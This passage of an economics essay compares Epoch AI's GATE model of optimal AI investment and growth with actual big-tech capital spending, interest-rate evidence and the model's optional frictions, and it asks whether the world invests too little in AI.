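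Forecasts for 2027 have also stayed high. Goldman Sachs strategists expect the five companies to spend $1.2 trillion, compared with a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

The companies keep changing their spending plans. In January 2026, the four largest expected to spend a little over $640 billion that year, and by July they expected $720–745 billion. A planner with perfect foresight would have known the right figure in January. These companies seem to be learning about demand for AI or about how fast they can build.

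They are also spending more than their current business brings in. Free cash flow, the money a company has left after running its business and paying for its investments, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion for the four largest companies together. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. A company that invested a fixed share of last year's revenue would not get into this position, so the managers of these companies must be counting on income that AI hasn't yet produced.

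### The size of the gap

According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in 2025. That is 66 times what the five companies spent that year, 33 times the June forecast for 2026, 31 times the latest forecast for 2026 and 23 times the estimate for 2027. If the companies raised their spending by 50 percent a year after 2027, they would reach $25 trillion around 2035.

The numerator and denominator of these ratios don't quite match. The numerator covers AI spending worldwide, while the denominator covers only five companies. However, those companies' totals also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Other estimates differ in what they count.

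| What the estimate covers | 2026 spending | GATE's $25 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five US companies, June forecast | $755 billion | 33 |
| The same five plus smaller US AI companies | $843 billion | 30 |
| Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | 26 |
| AI infrastructure only, estimated from chip sales | $765 billion | 33 |

The second row is from Wachter and Wachter's presentation slides, which add xAI and several companies that rent out AI chips. The third is a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, which also expects the same nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). The last row is from *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis by Lee and Greenbaum (2026). They took Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data-center sales, assumed that Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending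 on AI computing, and added the cost of the buildings and power that the chips would need. They describe the result as a framework for testing assumptions rather than a forecast. It is close to the five-company total, which suggests that the total's omission of the rest of the world and its inclusion of non-AI spending roughly cancel out.

Research makes a bigger difference because GATE's budget includes research into chips and algorithms, much of which companies record as salaries and other running costs instead of capital expenditure. When Epoch AI announced the model, it put computing hardware alone at more than $11 trillion. Comparing that figure with Lee and Greenbaum's $765 billion, the closest match, reduces the gap to a factor of about 14.

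Comparing GATE's 2025 budget with spending in 2026 or 2027 also makes actual spending look closer to the planner's than it is, because the planner would have kept investing in those years.

The gap is also much smaller in chips than in dollars, because GATE's penalty for rapid expansion uses up nearly all of the planner's hardware budget. Real companies pay more when chips are scarce, but far less than $1,000 for chips worth one dollar.

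Some investment doesn't appear in the capital expenditure figures when the companies commit to it. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings once they are finished. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capital expenditure for the year. Some of Oracle's customers pay for chips in advance or supply their own. The exact multiple therefore depends on the definition of investment, but these items are far too small to fill a gap of more than $20 trillion a year.

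### The growth forecast for 2027

GATE's growth forecasts are as far from experience as its investment figures. World output has grown by around 3 percent a year in recent decades, and in January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2 percent for 2027. GATE's default run forecasts 23 percent, which Potlogea and Ho don't believe either. Growth of 23 percent would add about $25 trillion to world output in one year, or four-fifths of what the United States produces.

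AI already affects growth, mainly through spending on data centers rather than the work that AI does once they are running. US output rose by 2.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025, and AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that growth, according to an estimate that Wachter and Wachter cite.

But ordinary growth in 2027 won't refute GATE's account of automation. GATE's 23 percent growth occurs in a simulated world that has invested trillions of dollars a year in AI since 2025, which the real world hasn't done. If recent trends continue, training runs will reach GATE's threshold for new automation around the middle of 2027, and the size that lets AI do 30 percent of tasks around the start of 2029. If AI could do that many tasks and growth were still about 3 percent several years later, GATE's equations would be much harder to defend.

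### From spending to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI must be for companies' spending to make sense. They divide the US economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector:

output = *z*<sup>2/3</sup> × *K*<sup>1/3</sup>

*K* is the AI sector's capital and *z* is its productivity. Usually *z* stays the same, but occasionally a boom multiplies it by *b*. Companies have to install next year's capital before they know whether a boom will happen.

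A company should keep adding capital until the last dollar just earns its cost. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require a return of 15 percent a year and that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents. If *p* is the chance of a boom next year, the condition is:

1/3 × (*z* / *K*)<sup>2/3</sup> × (1 − *p* + *p* × *b*<sup>2/3</sup>) = 0.15 + 0.25

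The first two terms are what an extra dollar of capital would produce if productivity stayed the same. The third term raises that amount to account for the chance of a boom. If *p* and the required return don't change, *K* has to rise in proportion to *z*, so a company that has become twice as productive will want twice as much capital.

This makes it possible to work backward from spending to *b*:

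1. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If that was just enough to replace the 25 percent that wore out, they had $620 billion of capital.
2. They are on course to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.
3. Suppose that they expand to the new level of capital in the first year and then replace what wears out for three more years. Total spending is then $620 billion × (0.25 + *b* − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × *b*).
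4. This equals $2,452 billion when *b* is about 2.7.

So the spending makes sense if the AI sector is about 2.7 times as productive as it was before the boom. The companies' capital would grow from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion, and more than half of the $2,452 billion in spending would replace worn-out equipment.

The estimate doesn't depend much on how fast equipment wears out. Lee and Greenbaum put the usual estimate of an AI chip's life at four to six years. Oracle's experience supports the longer end of this range. According to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's account of Oracle's September 2026 earnings call, the company renewed or resold all its expiring chip contracts at prices 20 percent above the original ones, though most of the chips were at least four years old. The same calculation gives a *b* of 2.3 if equipment lasts six years, and 2.9 if it wears out at GATE's rate of 30 percent a year.

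More recent spending figures also make little difference. Using $800 billion for 2026 and Goldman's $1.2 trillion for 2027 raises *b* to 2.8.

The required return matters more, since it drops out of the calculation only if it stays constant. If investors required 15 percent before the boom and 20 percent afterward, perhaps because AI now looks riskier, companies would need a 3.2-fold rise in productivity to justify the same spending.

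The same method gives a sense of how extreme GATE's budget is. For the five companies to justify spending $25 trillion in a single year, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 41-fold. (This overstates what GATE's planner must believe, because Wachter and Wachter's calculation has no penalty for expanding quickly.)

### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030, each the same size as the first. The growth figures in the table are what AI adds to US output by 2030, on top of ordinary growth.

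| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI productivity compared with before the boom | Cumulative extra growth | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 5 points | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 20 points | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 58 points | 39% |

(The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the last scenario, but its abstract and results give 58.)

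Weighted by these probabilities, AI adds about 26 points, of which only the first 5 are inferred from what companies spend. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent probability because forecasts of advanced AI differ widely and 50 percent expresses the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. A reader who thinks another boom is unlikely can accept everything they infer from the spending and still expect AI to add only about 5 points by 2030. That is still much more than Daron Acemoglu's estimate of less than 2 percent over ten years.

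Even the singularity scenario is mild compared with GATE. The 58 points, spread over seven years, come to about 8 points a year. After all three booms, the AI sector's desired capital would total $12.8 trillion, about half of what GATE's planner spends in its first year.

The payoff in GATE is also larger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total, about the same as the world's labor income. To produce that much, the AI sector would need roughly three more booms after the first, and the singularity scenario has only two.

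The model also shows that companies might invest heavily without being anywhere near certain about automation. Once the chance of another boom rises to 50 percent, the best level of capital increases by 78 percent, from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion, before anyone knows whether the boom will come. Companies would spend $1.7 trillion in 2028 to reach that level. Their spending would drop to $740 billion in 2029 if no boom came, but if one did, they would want to spend $5.8 trillion, although in practice they couldn't build that fast.

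Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to estimate the chance of a boom in the years after 2030. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends equal to 1.06 percent of their share prices. If shareholders require a return of about 8 percent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent yearly chance of a boom would make the AI sector grow that fast on average. This is weaker evidence than the spending because it applies a growth rate for all large companies to the AI sector alone and leaves out share buybacks, through which companies return a lot of money to their owners. Counting buybacks would lower the growth that shareholders need to expect.

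### Why spending accelerates

The 2.7-fold estimate treats four years of investment as the response to a single boom, but the timing of that investment doesn't match what the models predict. If companies could expand freely, they would invest nearly all of the money at once. Economists usually make models more realistic by adding an adjustment cost that rises with the square of investment. Companies then spread the expansion over several years, but they still invest most at the beginning, when they are furthest from the amount of capital they want, and less as they approach it.

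The table illustrates this with Wachter and Wachter's figures, in billions of dollars. The middle column uses a simple rule from their later scenarios, in which companies close a third of the remaining gap each year.

| Year | No adjustment costs | A third of the gap closed each year | Actual or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,204 | 505 | 226 |
| 2025 | 417 | 475 | 381 |
| 2026 | 417 | 456 | 755 |
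| 2027 | 417 | 443 | 1,090 |

Actual AI spending starts low and accelerates. Wachter and Wachter point out that the standard model of adjustment costs predicts the opposite after a single shock, however slowly companies adjust. They leave open how to model these costs for AI, where companies have to wait for factories to make the chips and for power to run them.

Such delays could explain part of the acceleration. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Lee and Greenbaum list queues for grid connections, slow permits, and shortages of transformers and skilled workers. Companies may have wanted far more capacity in 2024 than they could get.

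Managers may also have become more optimistic each year, in response to several pieces of good news instead of one. In that case, no single year's spending is enough to predict what they will believe next. Or they may already be preparing for booms that they think might come later. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this would lower their estimate of the boom that has already happened, because some of the spending would be preparation for a later one.

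The timing is a problem for GATE too, because its hardware penalty doesn't stop the AI budget from jumping to $25 trillion in the first year. Some of the 2025 gap may therefore come from how GATE models construction speed rather than from a difference in beliefs about AI.

### Bubbles and races

The 2.7-fold estimate describes what managers need to believe for their spending to make sense, but they could be wrong. If AI proves less useful than they expect, customers won't pay for more of it, the investments will lose money and some companies may go bankrupt. Wachter and Wachter write that without a boom the build-out would be "the largest misallocation of capital in history", and they compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers turned out to need.

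Wasted capital doesn't always mean that the technology has failed. American railroads eventually abandoned about 63 percent of their track, but they abandoned most of it decades after the construction boom, once cars and highways had taken over. Output per person had nearly tripled in the meantime.

Competition could also make companies spend too much without anyone overestimating AI, if each invests in the hope of taking most of the market. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this argument for research races in 1980. The five companies are building for overlapping markets.

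Wachter and Wachter test whether such a race could explain their result by repeating the calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. They conclude that the implied gain is large even for individual companies.

This doesn't rule out a race for market share. If each company expected to double its share, each would want about twice as much capital even if AI never improved, and that would appear in the calculation as a doubling of productivity. Oracle's figure probably reflects its hope of catching up with larger rivals more than how useful AI is.

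Other problems make the estimate too low. Including the smaller AI companies would raise it. So would accounting for the timing of the spending, most of which comes near the end of the period, so less of it has gone into replacing worn-out equipment. Wachter and Wachter's slides put *b* at 3.4 to 5.0 with this correction. Managers who are cautious, or who limit capacity to keep prices high, would also invest less than their beliefs justify. Managers may therefore believe *b* is higher than 2.7, even if AI turns out to deliver less than that.

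Outside investors seem less sure than managers. In October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after it reported results, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent. Both companies had missed analysts' expectations for earnings and revenue, so spending wasn't the only reason for the falls. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent even though it also planned to spend heavily. Lenders have become more cautious. The investment bank Jefferies reported that tech companies' borrowing costs and the price of insuring their debt had risen noticeably, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Christopher Wood, who writes a Jefferies newsletter, thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

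The income that companies need depends on what they count as success. Goldman's strategists estimate that the five would have to earn about $300 billion a year from AI over the next few years to break even. Wachter and Wachter's stricter condition requires each dollar of equipment to earn 40 cents a year after labor and other costs, so the companies' $1.67 trillion of equipment has to earn about $670 billion a year.

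### Evidence from interest rates

Spending by five companies reveals what a few managers believe, whereas interest rates reflect the decisions of everyone who saves or borrows. People who foresee a boom require a higher return before they will save. With GATE's preferences, they require 34 percent if they expect consumption to grow by 20 percent a year. In May 2026, a 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded 2.7 percent, so savers aren't certain that an enormous boom is coming.

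Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 essay and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They add that expecting a catastrophe should also raise interest rates, because someone who thinks AI may kill everyone in 20 years has less reason to save for year 30. High rates wouldn't show whether people expected AI to go well or badly, but low rates would be evidence against both. The 2023 essay concluded that markets weren't pricing in either outcome within 30 years.

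The argument requires interest rates to rise with expected growth, a link that some earlier research had questioned. Chow and his co-authors tested this link by comparing countries. They used surveys of expected inflation to calculate inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates, and found that these rates were higher where people expected faster growth.

It is less clear how much probability low rates can rule out. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner if, by then, AI has either made everyone so rich that the payment hardly matters or killed everyone. If the chance of this is *q*, the bond's price falls by a fraction *q*, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − *q*) / 30.

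| Chance of a boom or catastrophe within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |
| 99% | 15.4 points |

Inflation-adjusted yields are too low for savers to think a boom is nearly certain, but a 25 percent chance of one would raise yields by only one percentage point. That rise would be hard to detect because nobody knows what yields would be without AI. Government borrowing, central banks and the demand for safe assets can each move them by a point or more.

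Risk aversion makes the effect even harder to see. Late in their paper, Wachter and Wachter drop the assumption that investors supply money at a fixed return and calculate interest rates for a household that faces a 4 percent chance of a boom each year. In the extreme case where AI makes up the whole economy, each boom raises consumption by 93 percent.

| Household's risk aversion | Safe interest rate without AI | Safe rate with booms | Extra return on stocks without AI | Extra return with booms |
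|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 4.5% |

On average, these booms add about 3.7 percentage points a year to growth. If the household were certain of this extra growth every year, the safe interest rate would rise by 3.7 points. Because booms come by chance, the rate rises by at most 2 points, and by less than 0.1 for a very cautious household. A cautious household values a safe bond mainly for futures without a boom, when it is no richer than before. It also demands a higher return on stocks because they do best when it is already rich and needs money least.

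Faster growth could even lower the yield on government bonds, because it would make public debt easier to repay and lenders would worry less about default. For the United States, Wachter and Wachter estimate that this might offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any increase in the yield.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoid guessing what yields would be without AI by measuring how US bond yields changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, both on government bonds, ordinary and inflation-protected, and on corporate bonds. If each new model had convinced investors that a boom was closer, these yields should have risen.

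In Andrews and Farboodi's model of a single representative household, the falls imply that investors either came to expect slower growth in consumption or came to see extreme outcomes, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, as less likely. Greater uncertainty about growth doesn't seem to explain the results.

This evidence has limitations. Developers released only a modest number of major models in those two years, and over several weeks bond yields also respond to inflation figures and central-bank decisions. Investors usually knew a release was coming, so the change in yields reflects how the model compared with their expectations, and even an impressive model could disappoint them.

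Modeling savers as a single household may matter even more. Many savers earn their living from work that AI could take over and own few shares in AI companies. If a new AI model made them fear for their jobs, they might save more, which would lower yields even though they expected total output to grow faster. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument faces the same difficulty, because interest rates depend on how rich savers themselves expect to be, and a boom whose gains went to a small group of owners might barely change that.

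## Adding doubt, spillovers and immobile workers

To see what might tame GATE's growth forecasts, its developers built three add-ons, which are optional features that a user can switch on:

- The R&D wedge makes the planner underestimate what research spending achieves.
- Investor uncertainty makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do.
- Labor reallocation frictions keep workers in their old jobs after AI has learned to do them.

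Potlogea and Ho reported the following results.

| Add-ons switched on | Result |
|---|---|
| None | AI investment in 2025 is 24% of GWP |
| R&D wedge of 10 | AI investment in 2025 barely changes |
| R&D wedge of 10, and a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks | AI investment in 2025 is about 15% of GWP |
| Both of these, and workers who can't change jobs | The economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks |

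Fifteen percent of world output is about $16.5 trillion a year, or 43 times what the five largest American spenders invested in 2025. The add-ons therefore close only a small part of the gap, partly because of how Epoch AI designed them.

### A planner who underrates research

Companies keep only part of the benefit of their research, so they spend less on it than a planner would. Epoch AI imitates this effect by giving GATE's planner a false belief. The planner treats each dollar of research as if it were only 1/ξ of a dollar, where ξ is the R&D wedge. The default is 8, and users can choose anything from 2 to 20. In the research equation, the planner replaces the budget *R* with *R*/ξ:

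perceived growth rate of *E* = θ × (*R* / ξ)<sup>λ</sup> × *E*<sup>−φ</sup> × Λ

The wedge therefore multiplies the planner's expected progress by ξ<sup>−λ</sup>. With λ at its default of 0.14, a wedge of 10 reduces expected progress by only 28 percent. At the model's starting budgets, the planner expects software efficiency to improve by 51 percent a year instead of 70, and hardware efficiency by 20 percent instead of 27.5.

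According to the technical paper, Epoch AI runs this version of the model in two steps:

1. The computer finds the plan that would be best if the planner's belief were true.
2. It then simulates that plan with the correct research equations.

From the first year, research goes better than the planner expected, but the planner never notices and never changes the plan. Epoch AI considered letting the planner re-plan every year, which would have taken much more computation.

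The small exponent λ also limits how far the planner cuts its research budget. Suppose each extra point of efficiency growth is worth a fixed amount to the planner, which spends on research until the last dollar brings in a dollar's worth of progress. Its budget is then proportional to ξ<sup>−λ/(1−λ)</sup>, and a wedge of 10 lowers the budget by 31 percent.

Hardware purchases limit the effect further, because the equation for them doesn't contain ξ. In Epoch AI's March 2025 figures, hardware is more than half of the planner's AI spending, so a 31 percent cut in research would lower the total by at most 15 percent. A planner who expects slower progress in algorithms may also buy more chips to make up for it.

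The formula that Epoch AI prints for the wedge appears to contain a mistake. Differentiating the perceived growth rate shows how much an extra dollar of research seems to achieve (leaving out Λ, as the paper does):

θ × λ × *E*<sup>−φ</sup> × (*R* / ξ)<sup>λ−1</sup> × 1/ξ

The paper and the online documentation both omit the final 1/ξ. Without it, a wedge of 10 would make an extra dollar of research look about seven times more productive, and the planner would want to spend ten times as much on research. Potlogea and Ho would surely have noticed this, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

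A more important problem is that the wedge applies to research spending when it should apply to the value the company receives from the results. A company that keeps a tenth of the benefits of its research still gets a full dollar's worth of research for each dollar it spends. GATE instead divides the spending by ten, and the exponent of 0.14 then removes most of the effect. The table compares the two approaches, again assuming that each point of efficiency growth is worth a fixed amount.

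| Wedge | Fall in perceived progress | Fall in research budget, GATE's method | Fall in research budget if the investor keeps 1/ξ of the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% | 55% |
| 8 | 25% | 29% | 91% |
| 10 | 28% | 31% | 93% |
| 20 | 34% | 39% | 97% |

Potlogea and Ho cite the small effect of the wedge as a reason to doubt that spillovers fully explain the gap. Their conclusion may still be right, since GATE's planner would spend trillions on hardware even if it did no research. But the test is much weaker than a wedge of 10 suggests. It also leaves out any benefits that owners of data centers and trained systems fail to capture.

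Epoch AI gives conflicting descriptions of what the wedge does after the planner has made its plan. In the documentation, it writes that the wedge also lowers the benefits of research to society, and calls the add-on quite conservative for that reason. In the paper's two-step description, only the planner's belief changes, and research is as productive as before. The planner chooses the same first-year budget either way, but later growth would be slower under the documentation's version.

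The wedge can't represent the overinvestment that Golub thinks possible when companies race to dominate a market, because that would require a value below 1 and the range starts at 2. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss whether this race or companies' failure to capture the benefits of their investment has the larger effect. Fradkin guesses the latter, but doesn't think the answer is obvious.

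### Doubt about where automation stops

The uncertainty add-on assigns probabilities to several possible ceilings on automation, such as 30, 80 and 100 percent of tasks, instead of making the planner certain of full automation. Each ceiling has its own automation function, which converts training compute into the share of tasks that can be automated. The functions are identical at first, but each levels off at its ceiling, after which more training doesn't make any more tasks automatable.

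The planner chooses the plan with the highest average welfare:

expected welfare = sum over all ceilings of (probability of the ceiling) × (welfare if that ceiling is the true one)

The planner can prepare a different plan for each thing it might learn. The functions are identical below the lowest ceiling, so nothing that happens there is evidence for one over another. The planner learns something only when AI passes a ceiling, which rules that ceiling out.

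In an example from the documentation, the planner starts with a 50 percent chance that AI stops at 50 percent of tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at 80 percent and a 20 percent chance that it can do everything. Once AI passes 50 percent of tasks, the first possibility is ruled out. Under the ordinary rule of probability, which the paper gives, the other two stay in proportion and become 60 and 40 percent. The documentation instead splits the first possibility's 50 points equally between them, which gives 55 and 45 percent. The difference doesn't affect Potlogea and Ho's test, which has only two possible ceilings, so the planner becomes certain that AI can do everything once it passes the lower one.

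### Why most of the spending survives

A 50 percent chance that automation stops early cuts the planner's budget by less than half, because much of what the planner buys is useful whether or not automation stops. Suppose the planner can make three purchases now. The figures below are invented and in trillions of dollars.

| Purchase | Cost | Value if AI stops at 30% | Value if AI can do everything | Average at even odds |
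|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching 30% of tasks sooner | 10 | 14 | 30 | 22 |
| More chips than those tasks need | 6 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| A head start on the hardest tasks | 8 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

A planner who is certain of full automation makes all three purchases and spends $24 trillion. A planner who gives full automation even odds skips only the head start on the hardest tasks and spends $16 trillion. It can still start on those tasks once AI has passed 30 percent, although it will have lost some time.

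The planner also stops buying the extra chips if it puts the chance of full automation below about 38 percent. But it always makes the first purchase, which pays for itself even if automation stops at 30 percent, so doubt about the ceiling never pushes its budget below $10 trillion.

GATE's planner is in a similar position because automating 30 percent of tasks is already worth a great deal. With plenty of digital workers, raising the automated share of tasks from 10 to 30 percent increases output by about half, or $57 trillion a year, even before the planner builds more machines. That is more than all the workers in the world now earn. The gain also arrives years before full automation.

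The household's dislike of risk also helps preserve this part of the budget. If full automation made the household ten times richer than it would be with a 30 percent ceiling, an extra dollar would bring it only about one twenty-eighth as much satisfaction. The planner therefore gives more weight to spending that pays off when automation stops early than to spending that pays off only when everyone is already rich.

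The published results give a rough idea of the value compute would still have if AI stops at 30 percent. GATE's hardware penalty rises with the fourth power of the amount bought, so the best hardware budget is proportional to the 4/3 power of the value of extra compute.

1. Investment fell from 24 to 15 percent of GWP, or to 0.63 of its original level.
2. The value of extra compute must therefore have fallen to 0.63<sup>3/4</sup>, or about 0.7 of what it was.
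3. At even odds, 0.7 is the average of 1 (if AI can do everything) and 0.4 (if it stops at 30 percent).

So extra compute seems to be about 40 percent as valuable with the low ceiling. This calculation assumes that the whole budget is hardware and that doubt caused the whole fall, since the wedge made little difference on its own.

If compute were worthless with the low ceiling, a planner who saw a 50 percent chance of that ceiling would still invest about 10 percent of GWP. The planner would cut its budget to the $381 billion that the five companies spent in 2025 only if the chance that compute was worth anything fell to about 4 percent.

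### Doubts that the planner never has

The planner is unsure only about where automation stops. It still knows how much compute each task below the ceiling requires, how many digital workers its chips can run and how much they will produce, all of which investors have reason to doubt.

Epoch AI's paper says it left out functions with a different shape because the evidence would soon rule them out. But that evidence may arrive too late to affect the first trillions of dollars of investment. With the default settings, new automation begins when the training run has grown 230-fold. If full automation requires 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, new automation begins only when the run has grown 24,000-fold. The planner couldn't distinguish between the two cases until the run had grown 230-fold.

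This kind of doubt would mainly give the planner a reason to train to the first threshold and see whether AI began to do new tasks before deciding whether to spend trillions, although GATE's hardware penalty would still make waiting costly. The doubt might not make AI look less valuable on average, because full automation could also be closer than expected.

AI in the simulations also always reaches the highest ceiling on the planner's list, whatever probabilities the user chooses. Users can set the highest ceiling to 80 percent, but then the planner knows from the start that AI can't do everything. No simulation shows a planner investing in the expectation that full automation is possible, only for AI to fall short. Research, too, can only exceed the planner's expectations, so neither add-on can produce the kind of overbuilding that skeptics of the AI boom fear.

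Epoch AI reports that the model generally behaves much as before if the ceiling on the share of tasks AI can eventually do is high enough. With a ceiling of 80 percent, unlimited digital labor raises output 14-fold, which is enough to make the household very rich.

### Workers who can't change jobs

With the third add-on, workers whose tasks AI takes over stay on those tasks instead of moving immediately to the remaining ones. The number of workers on each task changes only with population growth, which adds workers at the same rate to every task, including those AI already does. This is stricter than ruling out retraining, because young people also can't choose different work from their parents.

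Output then grows less because the remaining tasks get no extra hands. Suppose AI provides unlimited labor on a fraction *f* of tasks and the amount of capital stays the same. With GATE's default settings, output rises by these factors:

- 1 / (1 − *f*)<sup>1.65</sup> if workers can move
- 1 / (1 − *f*) if they can't

| Tasks AI can do | Output if workers can move | Output if they can't |
|---|---|---|
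| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

If AI went from doing 10 percent of tasks to 30 percent in two years, output could grow by 23 percent a year with mobile workers but only 13 percent with immobile ones. Assuming immobile workers, like assuming a lower ρ, makes no difference once AI can do every task.

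Epoch AI considers neither extreme realistic and intends them as limits between which the truth lies. The research it cites on trade and technology shocks typically finds that workers are slow to move between industries, occupations and regions. An intermediate version would be harder to solve, because the planner would have to consider when AI will take over each task before moving anyone to it.

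### All three together

With all three add-ons, growth reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the 20th century. The simulations still produce growth above 30 percent a year around full automation.

Immobile workers may account for much of the slowdown at this stage. If output follows the formula above, growth of 12 percent means that the share of all tasks done by AI is rising by about seven percentage points a year. If workers could move, automation at the same pace would produce growth of about 21 percent.

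By then AI has passed the 30 percent ceiling, so the planner knows it will go on to full automation and no longer holds back on investment. The economy still has fewer chips and machines than if the planner had been certain from the start. The 12 percent figure describes only this favorable outcome, and the planner initially saw a 50 percent chance that AI would never reach 40 percent of tasks.

Comparing growth at a given level of automation also doesn't show how long the economy took to reach that level. A planner that invests less at the start will probably reach it later. Golub thinks that various wedges could have large effects on timelines, because each year's investment depends on what earlier investment achieved.

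### Tuning the model to get the expected answer

Potlogea and Ho could have added more frictions until GATE's investment and growth looked realistic, but they worry that the more they add, the more they may be forcing the model to produce a result they already wanted. They therefore leave the add-ons off by default.

Their worry is reasonable, because little evidence supports the add-ons' settings. Epoch AI explains at length how it chose most of GATE's other settings, but it gives no source for the wedge's default of 8 or its range of 2 to 20. It also sets no default probabilities for the ceilings. With this much freedom, a user could get almost any investment figure between the default and a far lower one, so a match would prove nothing.

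The default version leaves frictions out, which is equivalent to assuming a wedge of 1, a 100 percent chance of full automation and workers who retrain instantly. Epoch AI didn't estimate these values from data either, and they are less plausible than many of the alternatives.

An implausible result is also evidence against the assumptions behind it. Benzell and Fradkin each put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, the model still predicted 10 percent growth in 2030. Benzell argues that a useful model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff, and that absurd results may mean the inputs are wrong. Potlogea and Ho also reject the 23 percent forecast, so they have the same reason to revise their assumptions. This would be circular only if they then presented the realistic results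 as support for the revised model.

Critics disagree about what a realistic result would be. Ryan Greenblatt, who also reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thinks the model is far too cautious because it effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people. He found even its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his median expectation. Tuning GATE until its growth forecasts looked right would therefore mean choosing whose opinion to match. Actual spending is a better target because people can measure it.

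A fairer test would take each friction from separate evidence, such as studies of how much innovators earn from their discoveries or how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. Modelers could then compare the results with facts they hadn't used. The add-ons should leave different traces:

- A wedge lowers research spending more than hardware spending.
- Doubt about a ceiling holds spending back until AI passes it, after which spending should jump.
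- Immobile workers reduce the growth that results from a given amount of automation.

Benzell would avoid the problem by removing the planner's choice. About a year before the episode, he suggested to Tamay Besiroglu that users set the saving rate themselves, since he thinks the household's preferences do little in GATE except determine that rate. Users could then enter actual investment and see how much automation it would produce. Nobody could tune the model to give the right level of investment, because that level would no longer be an output.

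Matching GATE to actual spending would also not show whether investors doubt that compute will pay off or expect others to receive most of the benefits. A planner would invest about $381 billion if it saw a 4 percent chance that extra compute would be worth anything. An investor who was certain that compute would pay off but expected to keep only 4 percent of the benefits would invest the same amount. That amount is right for the planner if the low odds are correct, but the investor would be spending far too little from society's point of view.

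## Does the gap show that the world invests too little?

Potlogea and Ho think the gap probably does show that the world invests too little in AI, at least to some degree. They argue that if GATE's budget is even close to right, current AI investment is too cautious, and people who call it a bubble are wrong.

Their argument depends on five premises:

1. With enough compute, AI can do every task.
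2. GATE includes the main obstacles between capable AI and higher output.
3. Real households would save and invest as the planner does.
4. Companies' gains from AI are close enough to society's gains for the planner's budget to be a fair standard.
5. More investment in AI is good on balance.

If AI can't do every task, or the obstacles are larger than GATE assumes, the planner's budget is too high. If households save differently, or companies capture little of AI's value, the budget could be right for society even though no real investor would choose it. If AI does enough harm, the world might be better off spending less than it does now.

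### Whether AI can do every task

Physical work is the obvious difficulty, and Epoch AI blamed it for the unrealistic size of the first-year budget. In GATE, a digital worker on the hardest task initially needs about $1 million worth of chips. If chips and algorithms improve to their limits, that falls to about a tenth of a cent. A robot also needs motors, joints and batteries, which won't become a billion times cheaper.

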